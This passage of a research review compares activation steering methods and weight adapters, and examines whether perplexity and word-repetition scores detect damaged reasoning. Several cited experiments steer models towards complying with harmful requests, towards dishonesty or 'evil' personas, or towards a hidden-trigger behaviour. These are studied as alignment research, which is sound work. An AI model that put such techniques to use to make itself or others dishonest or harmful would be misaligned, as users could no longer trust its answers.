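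COAST's light penalty on changes along rarely used directions doesn't follow from the off-distribution explanation, and in a way conflicts with it. A method for keeping activations where they normally lie would penalize those changes heavily, because even a small step along a rarely used direction looks abnormal. COAST is instead meant to leave alone the directions that carry most of the model's activity, even if the resulting activation is unusual.

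The tests used four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, steered towards complying with harmful requests. At the same success rate, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition on a set of small benchmarks. On Gemma 2 9B, for instance, addition reached a success rate of 30–40% only with a 10–20% loss of performance.

Most of the gain doesn't seem to come from the prices, though, because Slerp did almost as well without them. These are averages over the full range of strengths:

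| Model | Success, Slerp → COAST | Accuracy, Slerp → COAST | Grade-school maths, Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% | 67.7% → 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% | 60.3% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% | 61.7% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% | 83.4% → 85.2% |

The maths scores are the most interesting because they improved on all four models and maths was the only benchmark that needed several steps of working. But the maths benchmark had just 100 problems, and the largest gain was 2.3 points. The experiments also took only one step from the Slerp solution, so a fuller optimisation might do better.

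How the experiments implemented the target cosine probably matters more. Each token's target was t, a number between −1 and 1, multiplied by the absolute value of the token's existing cosine with d. A token that barely expressed the feature therefore barely moved, and steering couldn't increase the magnitude of any token's cosine with d. This limit applied to COAST and Slerp but not to plain addition.

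The paper also reports that its measure of collateral damage closely tracks lost accuracy on Qwen2.5 14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But both quantities change as steering gets stronger, so many other measures of steering strength would probably correlate just as well.

### Pushing only the tokens that need it

Several methods adjust the steering strength to the activation. The adaptive version of Angular Steering rotates only activations that already point towards the feature, which made perplexity lower and steadier. Without this condition, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, and some refusals to English prompts appeared in Chinese and other languages. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the strength to how far an input lies within the known distribution, and reports that the text stays coherent.

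Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, ran the most detailed comparison with a fixed coefficient. They trained a simple classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest replies, and did the same for compassionate and dismissive ones. The classifier supplies a steering direction v̂, of length 1, and a threshold m. Each token's position along that direction is ρ = h·v̂, and a token with ρ below m counts as misaligned. The three methods are:

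- **Fixed coefficient:** h' = h + αv for every token, where v points along v̂ and its length is the average gap between the two kinds of reply.
- **Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP):** h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, which moves every misaligned token to the same target s. The target is the average position of aligned replies plus α standard deviations.
- **Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP):** h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m. With α = 1 this reflects the token across the threshold, so a token just below m hardly moves.

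Suppose the threshold is 0, and aligned and misaligned replies average +3 and −3. With α = 1 for the fixed coefficient and StMP, and α = 0 for StTP, three tokens move as follows:

| Starting position | Fixed coefficient | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| −1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| +3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The fixed coefficient pushes the last token far past the normal range, although it was already aligned. The other two methods leave it alone.

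The experiments gave Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3.6-27B a malicious system prompt with instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, and tested whether steering could undo the effect. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Each cell below gives the trait score and then the coherence score, with steering applied to all tokens.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
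|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| StTP | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| StMP | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

The projection-based methods had no general advantage in coherence in these results. On honesty, the fixed coefficient matched or beat them on coherence, and on Qwen it restored far more honesty. On compassion, StMP scored eight points higher than the fixed coefficient on coherence on Llama but seven points lower on the trait, while on Qwen both projection-based methods restored more compassion at the same coherence. The team chose each method's settings to get the strongest trait without losing more than a tenth of normal coherence, which partly explains why the coherence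 scores are similar. At other settings, coherence fell sharply with the fixed coefficient, while the other two methods tolerated a wider range.

The cross-entropy results were similar. They measure how poorly the unsteered model, given the good prompt, predicts the first 50 tokens of each steered reply. On Llama, StTP and StMP had their lowest cross-entropy near the chosen settings for both traits. The fixed coefficient did too for compassion, but for honesty its cross-entropy rose at higher strengths. On Qwen, cross-entropy for the projection-based methods stayed well above that of normal aligned replies, and for the fixed coefficient it rose further still as strength increased. Cross-entropy under a good prompt also partly measures the trait, because an honest model assigns lower probability to dishonest replies, even well-written ones.

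The methods differ more on tasks unrelated to the steering. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. Under compassion steering it scored 82.1% with StMP, 78.3% with StTP and about 75% with the fixed coefficient. Under honesty steering it scored 78.9% with StMP but only 65.8% with StTP, slightly below the roughly 69% with the fixed coefficient. StTP and the fixed coefficient had restored nearly the same amount of honesty, so the projection-based method lost more accuracy for about the same change in behaviour. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. On Llama, the tokens of ordinary exam questions fell near or below it, so StTP pushed them all the way to its target. On Qwen, StTP lost at most about 2.5 points.

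The clearest gain at nearly equal behaviour change came from toxicity, a trait that the team hadn't used to develop the methods. On Llama, the fixed coefficient raised the non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, and StTP raised it to 83.1. A judge then compared answers to ordinary instructions from the steered and unsteered models, where 50% would mean no loss. At the same strength the fixed coefficient won only 6% of comparisons, while StTP won 44–51% across its whole range. (The team measured toxicity and win rates at slightly different layers.)

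Selective steering also did better in long conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed coefficient but stayed flat under StMP.

These methods probably don't succeed by keeping activations in their normal range. The best settings for StTP put its target 24 to 36 standard deviations beyond the average aligned reply. This overstates how abnormal the target is, because individual tokens vary more than averages over whole replies, but the push is still large. The advantage seems to come mainly from not steering most tokens.

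### Does better design remove the trade-off?

None of the main tests required long reasoning. Vu and Nguyen, Dang and Ngo, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* all used the same collection of small benchmarks, where only the 100 grade-school maths problems needed several steps of working. Scores on those problems also depend on formatting, and one steered 3-billion-parameter model lost marks for correct answers in the wrong form. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* had models write 128 tokens at a time. Herbster and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens, but the replies were conversational and the judge scored coherence as language quality.

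Their test closest to sustained reasoning was a game in which some players must deceive the others. Steering the deceivers towards honesty with StTP raised their opponents' win rate from 49% to 95%. The paper attributes this increase to honesty, arguing that the method does not measurably reduce capability. But the same honesty steering had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so the deceivers may also have played worse.

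*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) applied a norm-preserving edit during step-by-step reasoning, removing one direction from the last token after each step. The edit was meant to influence the reasoning itself, so the paper doesn't show whether a model can take on an unrelated trait and still reason well.

Those who think the trade-off is unavoidable can argue that all these methods improve it without removing it. They seem to be right about the tokens that are steered. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restores the norm after steering, yet beyond its chosen strength the effect levelled off while perplexity and repetition rose sharply. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, a design that halves the random shifts in unrelated answers lets the developer double α for the same loss, but the loss still grows with the square of α.

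The claim that steering must always damage unrelated abilities is too strong, because selective steering changes only the tokens that fall below a threshold. If no token in an unrelated question does, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without steering. Steering can still do harm if the threshold is in the wrong place, as it was for honesty on Llama, or if it disrupts the tokens that do need steering. That disruption matters most when the behaviour is part of the reasoning. For example, a model steered to be honest while it works out how its own mistake caused a failure may need steering on the same tokens that contain the argument. These experiments didn't measure how well a model reasons in that case.

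## The view that behaviour should be changed in the weights

Selective steering relies on a rule for choosing which tokens to steer, and it did harm when the rule's threshold was set wrongly. People who prefer to change the weights argue that training can find a better rule, since an adapter's effect already depends on the input. They also argue that training can protect coherence directly, because the training objective can penalise an adapter that disturbs the model's other predictions too much. Making a steering vector by averaging activations involves no such check.

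### An adapter with a limit on disruption

In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) used this principle to build a single adapter intended to make a model more honest at one setting of α and less honest at the opposite setting.

The adapter uses singular value decomposition, which describes what a weight matrix does in three steps. The matrix reads its input along a set of perpendicular directions V, multiplies each reading by a factor in S, and writes the results along another set of directions U. Clark selects 128 of these directions in each matrix, favouring those most active on the training prompts, and leaves the remainder, W_res, as it was. The adapted matrix is

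W'(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_res.

Training learns ΔS, which adjusts the factors, and R(α), which rotates the matrix's input directions. The rotation at −α exactly undoes the rotation at α, and setting α = 0 restores the original model.

The training data are 800 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest". The model writes nothing. Clark records the activations at the last token of each prompt, and without the adapter the two differ by a vector d. The adapter changes this difference by δ₊ at α = +1 and by δ₋ at α = −1. The main part of the objective contains the product

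cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d),

which is lowest when one setting widens the difference along d and the other narrows it. Another term requires the model's preference between two answers to rise at one setting and fall at the other. Nothing in training determines which sign means honesty, so Clark checks that afterwards on a small validation set.

An objective like this could also be met by wrecking the text, and the coherence barrier is there to prevent it. At each token of the training prompts, the barrier compares the next-token probabilities with and without the adapter:

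TV = ½ Σ |p_adapted(y) − p_original(y)|.

This quantity, the total variation, is the share of probability that the adapter has moved from some tokens to others. There is no penalty while TV stays below

θ = 0.3 · √(H + 0.1),

where H is the entropy of the original prediction, a measure of how undecided the model was. For a token the model was certain of, H = 0 and the limit is about 0.09. If the original model gave that token all the probability, the adapted one must leave it with at least 90%. With H = 2, which is about as undecided as a choice among seven equally likely tokens, the limit is about 0.43. Above the limit the penalty is −λ log((1 − TV)/(1 − θ)), where λ sets its strength, and it grows without bound as TV approaches 1. Clark combines the penalties so that the worst tokens count most, which stops a rare lapse from hiding in a good average.

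In principle this suits reasoning well. A model in the middle of a calculation is usually sure of the next digit and less sure of the next phrase, so the barrier protects the digits more. But the guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. Clark shows that the chance of the adapted and original models writing different texts is at most the sum of the limits over all tokens. For tokens the model is certain of, that sum passes 1 after 11 tokens, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Clark regards the bound as pessimistic, because models often recover from small disturbances.

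Clark also derives a limit on the rise in perplexity, but the derivation seems wrong. A token's probability can fall from 5% to zero while TV is only 0.05, and any text containing that token then has infinite perplexity. A more practical weakness is that the barrier operates only on the short training prompts, so training never checks the adapted model on a chain of thought it has written itself.

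### What else the adapter changed

Clark tested the adapter on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The prompt told the model to answer "My choice: Yes" or "My choice: No" immediately and write nothing else, so the main scores come from forced choices without reasoning. Clark added 40 control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, which a change in honesty should not affect.

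The summary score, Steering F1, rewards intended flips and penalises all others. On Gemma 3 1B, 29.9% of the honesty answers flipped as intended and 1.9% flipped the wrong way, a net 28.0%. Of the control answers, 47.0% flipped. If we treat these percentages as counts, precision is 28.0/(28.0 + 47.0), or 37%, and recall is 28%. Their harmonic mean is 32 on a scale of 0 to 100. Clark also gives more weight to answers the model was confident about and applies a further small penalty, which results in the published score of 31.2.

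Prompting the same model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, so the adapter appears nearly seven times as good. Much of that lead depends on the weighting, though. The same rough count gives prompting about 14, which cuts the lead to a little over twofold. Most of the answers that prompting flipped were ones the model had been close to undecided about.

Clark then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. The full method scored 21.4 in this experiment, well below the 31.2 in the main results, and Clark doesn't explain the gap. The score fell to 5.2 without the coherence barrier, and to 1.0 with LoRA in place of the singular-vector adapter. Removing the requirement that preferences move in opposite directions lowered it only to 17.5.

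These figures show that the barrier helps the adapter to steer, but they don't show directly that it keeps the model coherent, because Steering F1 measures only which answers flipped. Clark tried several ranks and variants of LoRA without success, and concluded that they failed because they change weights instead of activations. But the singular-vector adapter changes weights too. LoRA failed when trained on this objective to do opposite things at opposite settings, which is harder than adding one behaviour.

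The flipped control answers are the most worrying result. The table gives the share of honesty answers that flipped as intended and the share of control answers that flipped at all. For models above 4 billion parameters, the adapter figures are the best of several exploratory runs.

| Model | Adapter: honesty | Adapter: controls | Prompting: honesty | Prompting: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.9% | 47.0% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
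| Gemma 3 4B | 6.3% | 17.0% | 20.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 67.9% | 33.9% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2% | 19.2% | 6.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.3% | 45.3% | 19.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 50.6% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

In all six models, the adapter flipped a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers. Prompting didn't reliably affect fewer control answers than the adapter did, and on the two 4-billion-parameter models it affected far more.

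Some of this may be the trait spreading rather than damage, since a model pushed towards dishonesty might also give false answers to sums. Clark's figures for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model partly fit this explanation. Moving α from −1 to +1 shifted the log-ratio of the two answers by 0.8 towards honesty on the dilemmas and by 1.0 towards the correct answer on maths. But it also shifted the log-ratio by 1.6 on questions of arbitrary preference, which honesty can't explain.

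Clark gives one example of the adapted OLMo model explaining its choice. The text is fluent at all three settings, but each time the model recommends the same white lie in nearly the same words.

### Does it matter where the change is made?

The argument for weights combines two claims: that training finds better interventions than averaging does, and that the weights are the right place to intervene. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, which allows us to separate the two. A judge scored how clearly each response expressed a target concept and whether it still addressed the instruction, both from 0 to 2. These are the changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B on English prompts:

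| Method | What it does | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a context written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| LoRA | Trains a small weight change | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to a few activation directions | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| A-PSR | Trains a vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
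| DiffMean | Adds a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

LoRA did much better than the difference of averages and lost less fluency. But the two trained activation methods came close to LoRA, and both had a better ratio than full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that learned interventions generally beat directions taken from activation statistics. Most of LoRA's advantage over a plain vector therefore seems to come from training, whether the change is made in the weights or the activations. The ratios are only a rough guide, because the methods worked at different strengths, and full fine-tuning covered 13 concepts while the others covered 50.

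*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on ordinary benchmark tasks. Interventions trained on the residual stream at the end of each layer came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. These interventions respond to the input, however, so the result doesn't show that a constant vector could do the same.

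Training also needs enough data. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) trained LoRA on the small sets of contrasting examples that researchers normally use to build steering vectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA steered the model less than the paper's activation method did and lost more accuracy on unrelated benchmarks. Under similar conditions, *Steer2Edit* (2026) found that full fine-tuning followed much the same trade-off curve as activation steering, and that rank-1 LoRA barely changed the model.

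*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared steering with an adapter that, like Clark's, is built on singular vectors. On tests of logical validity, the adapter did about as well as steering or slightly better on Qwen and Gemma models, and worse on Mistral 7B. We would expect a clearer result if the weights were plainly the better place to make changes that affect reasoning.

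### How fine-tuning damages reasoning

Training can also damage a chain of thought, as researchers documented before reasoning models became common. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense or mathematical questions. The medical and common-sense training examples gave only the answers. After fine-tuning, all three models were less accurate on grade-school maths when they reasoned step by step, and the smallest model generally lost the most accuracy.

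Lobo and colleagues also tested whether the written steps still affected the answer, by cutting the chain short or replacing its later steps with filler. If the answer stays the same, those steps probably did little to produce it. Llama's answers stayed the same more often after fine-tuning on the medical or common-sense questions, while fine-tuning made little difference to the two GPT models' results. The decline appeared at LoRA ranks of 8, 16 and 32.

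When asked about a man with a painful eye, for example, the fine-tuned Llama listed his symptoms, said the condition was serious, and then repeated this in step after step. This repetition may explain part of the result, since cutting a repeated step removes no information the model could have used. The original model's reasoning was also flawed, since it argued for herpes simplex and then chose herpes zoster.

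These models were built before long reasoning became a standard part of training, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the same problem appears in models trained specifically to reason. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set had the same brief thought before every refusal, and another had long reasoning.

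| | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on brief refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The brief refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it learned to reason. The reasoned refusals reduced accuracy much less but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "safety tax".

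It is hard to tell how much of this loss comes from the examples' safety content and how much from their form. A model that sees the same brief thought 1,000 times over five rounds of training may learn to stop thinking. Huang and colleagues had no control condition with brief thoughts and harmless questions, but *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) comes close to providing one. It fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, with the thinking left empty or taken out. Valid reasoning traces rapidly disappeared even as accuracy on chemistry rose, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the damage. The training had nothing to do with safety, which shows that the form of the examples can cause such damage by itself.

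Reasoned refusals also lowered accuracy, so the form of the refusals doesn't fully explain the loss. They lowered the GPQA score of another model, LIMO 32B, by 8 points and didn't make its harmful answers any rarer. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off between safety and accuracy than longer reasoning did.

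A smaller weight change may avoid most of the loss. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), LoRA adapters made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while accuracy in maths, science and coding stayed close to the original. Rank 1 gave the best balance between safety and reasoning, and ranks higher than the task needed reduced the models' original abilities. In *Steer2Edit*, however, rank-1 LoRA had hardly any effect, so the right rank probably depends on the behaviour and the amount of data.

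Another remedy is to include good reasoning in the training objective, which is the original argument for changing the weights. Reinforcement learning usually rewards correct final answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that this often made the written reasoning less faithful as training went on, in models that take images as well as text. Rewarding a correct answer only when a consistent chain of thought supported it helped keep the reasoning and the answer in agreement.

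*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) similarly changes a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. The usual version keeps any solution with the right answer, however the model reached it. The revised version also discourages steps that depend on earlier material that the argument doesn't support. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the idea to safety, first teaching the model to reason about safety and then training it with several rewards that a program can check.

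All three methods evaluate the reasoning itself. Clark's barrier imposes a much weaker requirement, since it only keeps next-token probabilities close to the original model's on short prompts. So coherence can be part of the training objective, but training won't keep a chain of thought coherent if the objective doesn't cover it.

### Adapters that act like vectors

Whether to change weights or activations would matter less if the two often had the same effect. Wang and colleagues found that their single-layer adapters shifted activations almost entirely along one line. They also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks, and these generalised as well as the adapters or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger.

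The trained vectors differed from those that averaging would have produced. Some adapters taught a model what a made-up function name stood for. Their vectors barely resembled the activation on the real concept minus the activation on the made-up name, and vectors from separate training runs barely resembled each other. Many different vectors can apparently produce the same behaviour, so when an averaged vector works poorly, another may still work well.

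A constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A trained vector, added at the final token of every prompt, reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector was the same each time, but it changed what information the later layers used from earlier in the prompt, and only some prompts contained the trigger.

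Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turned adapters into vectors systematically. Let h(x, s) be the activation for input x when an adapter runs at strength s. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s,

with the derivative taken at s = 0. The last term has the form of a steering update, except that the derivative differs from one input to the next. Kunda and colleagues average it over many inputs to get one vector. The result leaves out effects that grow with s², along with all variation between inputs.

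A fixed vector is a good substitute for a rank-1 adapter, which adds (a·x)b, when a·x is similar across inputs. Suppose a·x is 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 for three inputs. The average addition is 2b, so adding 2b to every input closely matches the adapter. If the values are 6, 0 and 0, the average is still 2b, but the vector adds only a third of what the adapter would to the first input and changes two inputs that the adapter leaves alone.

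The experiments used adapters trained to make three small models answer in elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language, alone and in combination. Vectors derived from the adapters produced the requested style 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for Contrastive Activation Addition, 30.3% for the best other steering method and 79.9% for the adapters. Part of the gap between the vectors and the adapters arises because the vectors acted at one layer and the adapters at all of them. The classifiers checked only for style, so these figures don't measure coherence.

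*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) also tested averaged shifts, using a half-billion-parameter model. The vector closely matched the weight change when that change came from a single step of ordinary training, but only partly when it came from a random search.

The translation seems to lose more for some behaviours than for others. The vectors in *First-Order Steering* produced bullet points 65.9% of the time, against 94.4% for the adapters, but analogies only 19.8% of the time, against 74.8%. A single averaged vector may do so much worse at analogies because an analogy has to fit the question, whereas bullet points look much the same for any question.

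## Whether fluency scores reveal damaged reasoning

Most steering studies check for side effects with a quick measure of the text, usually perplexity, because checking an argument step by step takes much longer. These measures can be unreliable even for fluency. Most of them also can't detect a wrong inference, so a model can score well on them even when its reasoning is incoherent.

### Perplexity

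To compute perplexity, a scoring model reads a text of N tokens and gives each one a probability based on the tokens before it. Then

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, but predictable text isn't necessarily good.

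A fluency score depends on who wrote the text and which model scores it. Researchers usually have the unsteered model, or a separate one, score what the steered model wrote. Letting the steered model score its own text would be risky, because a model stuck in a loop tends to assign high probability to the repeated text. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, instead had the steered model score answers that the unsteered model had written. Steering Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1 raised perplexity on almost every topic. That increase shows that steering changed the model, but not that it made the model worse. When they steered a small Gemma model with a feature for French, its predictions improved most on a French text and worsened most on a Dutch one, which is roughly the expected effect of a French feature.

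A bigger problem for reasoning is that perplexity is an average, so one error that ruins the answer hardly affects it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for copying strings of zeros and ones. Suppose a transformer can copy some endless string correctly and confidently, however much of it appears in the prompt. Then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity, because changing one bit in a very long prompt barely affects its output. For example, a model asked to copy 999 zeros followed by a 1 may write 1,000 zeros. If it gives each of the first 999 zeros a probability near 1 and the correct final digit a probability of 0.01, the perplexity of the correct answer is about 1.005, which is nearly perfect. Tests on a small transformer and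 on Gemma 3 4B showed the predicted pattern, though Gemma's results were noisy.

Perplexity also mixes up accuracy and confidence. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c, then

log PPL = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c).

A model that is right 80% of the time with 75% confidence has a perplexity of 1.66, while one that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a perplexity of 2.01. The more accurate model gets a worse score. An intervention that makes a model more or less confident can therefore change its perplexity without changing any of its answers.

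### Counting repeated words

Steered models often fail by repeating themselves, and an evaluator can detect this without using a model. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Distinct-n is the same ratio for sequences of n words, so distinct-2 uses pairs of words. Both are lower for more repetitive text.

A steered 3-billion-parameter model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The sentence has ten words, six of them different. Suppose the scoring model gives the words of the first copy a typical probability of 0.1 and every later word 0.95, because it has seen the pattern:

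| Copies of the sentence | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.3 |

The text gets worse with every copy. Both counts fall accordingly, but perplexity also falls, which an evaluator would normally read as an improvement.

A list of random words with no repeats has a perfect type-token ratio of 1, even though it is incoherent. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because any writer reuses common words, and a good mathematical argument constantly reuses its terms. The ratio is therefore useful only when compared with that of unsteered text of the same length on the same questions.

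### How the cheap measures compare with a judge

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues compared these measures across several methods in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tried to make models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots, lungs or golf, in response to prompts like "Tell a secret". They used four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow instructions. The methods were prompting, small LoRA adapters, and three kinds of steering:

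- Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), here applied at every attention layer.
- Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a direction found by a classifier.
- Linear AcT, which maps the usual distribution of activations onto the distribution for text about the concept.

For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens, with the models' thinking mode off. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model rated each continuation 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for presence of the concept and for relevance to the prompt. They computed perplexities with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model.

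The team also rated 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their agreement with the judge, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for the concept and 0.46 for relevance. On fluency, the judge and the human rater gave the same score in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and differed by two points in only 15. Much of the disagreement on relevance came from continuations that the judge accepted but the human raters didn't because they merely elaborated on the prompt, for example by defining "belief" when the prompt said to explain a belief.

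The rank correlation with judged fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio. Perplexity was much lower for a continuation that consisted of "carrots are carrot" repeated six times (4.29) than for the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" (50.31). Their type-token ratios, 0.17 and 0.86, ranked them correctly. LoRA also tended to produce unusual, literary sentences that had high perplexity but nothing wrong with them.

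The 0.81 figure comes from 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method. It shows that the ratio ranks methods well, but not that the ratio can grade a single answer. The figure also depends on how these methods fail. Macocco and colleagues doubt the ratio would be sensitive enough for subtler methods that don't make a model repeat the target word.

On the base models, steering that successfully introduced the concept caused a large loss of fluency and relevance. CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and LoRA were better at introducing the concept and produced more fluent text. When the task was instead to reduce toxic language, all three steering methods did better than prompting or LoRA.

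The instruction-tuned models stayed fluent mainly because steering barely introduced the concepts. But steering can strongly affect such models, as CAA did with Llama 2 Chat. The weak effect may depend on the task, because a model following a clear instruction is unlikely to mention an unrelated concept such as carrots. Either way, a high fluency score can come from an intervention that did nothing, so fluency is informative only alongside a measure of the intervention's effect.

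### A collapse that the usual checks missed

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser". GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. One example shows how quickly coherence can go. Qwen already had a prompt telling it to be funny, and the question was how to recycle household items:

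| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 lowered coherence by 33 points and raised humour by 3. At a strength of 2, most of the answer was the word "like".

The usual checks gave little warning of such collapses. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was incoherent. This may be because the steering acted only on the response, which can be a single letter on a multiple-choice exam, leaving almost nothing to disrupt. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. On Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether the model was steered towards or away from the persona, although coherence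 collapsed at much lower strengths when it was steered towards it. Perplexity followed coherence more closely on Llama, so it can be of some use.

Benchmark scores and judged coherence can differ the other way too. Hao and colleagues found that judged coherence fell much more slowly with steering strength in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model. But when they tested the models on MMLU, using vectors built from 89 examples, the 70B model lost 8.4% of its score while the 8B model gained 3.7%. The two tests used different questions, so both results may be right, but either test alone could mislead a researcher about which model is safer to steer.

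### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to intervene, because it carries everything the model has computed so far and a vector extracted from it picks up unrelated material. They looked for the place where the persona first appears. In each layer, a set of attention heads brings in information from earlier tokens, and the heads' outputs add up to the layer's attention output. For each head i, the team calculated

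sᵢ = vᵢ · v,

where vᵢ is the difference between the head's average output with and without the persona, and v is the same difference for the whole attention output. A head has a high score if it contributes a lot to the persona.

Three heads stood out in layer 20 of Qwen (layer 19 for hallucination), and three in layer 14 of Llama. When the team switched off the high-scoring heads, starting with these, the models expressed the persona much less, even when prompted to, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady.

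The team then compared steering these heads with steering the residual stream at the same layer. For every coherence level from 80 up to the highest that all methods reached, they took each method's strongest persona score at that level or better, then averaged these scores. Steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For humour on Qwen, steering the three heads averaged 60.7, against 17.8 for the residual stream at the end of the layer. The main exceptions were attempts to strengthen harmful personas on Llama. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after attention scored 56.3, against 38.5 for the heads.

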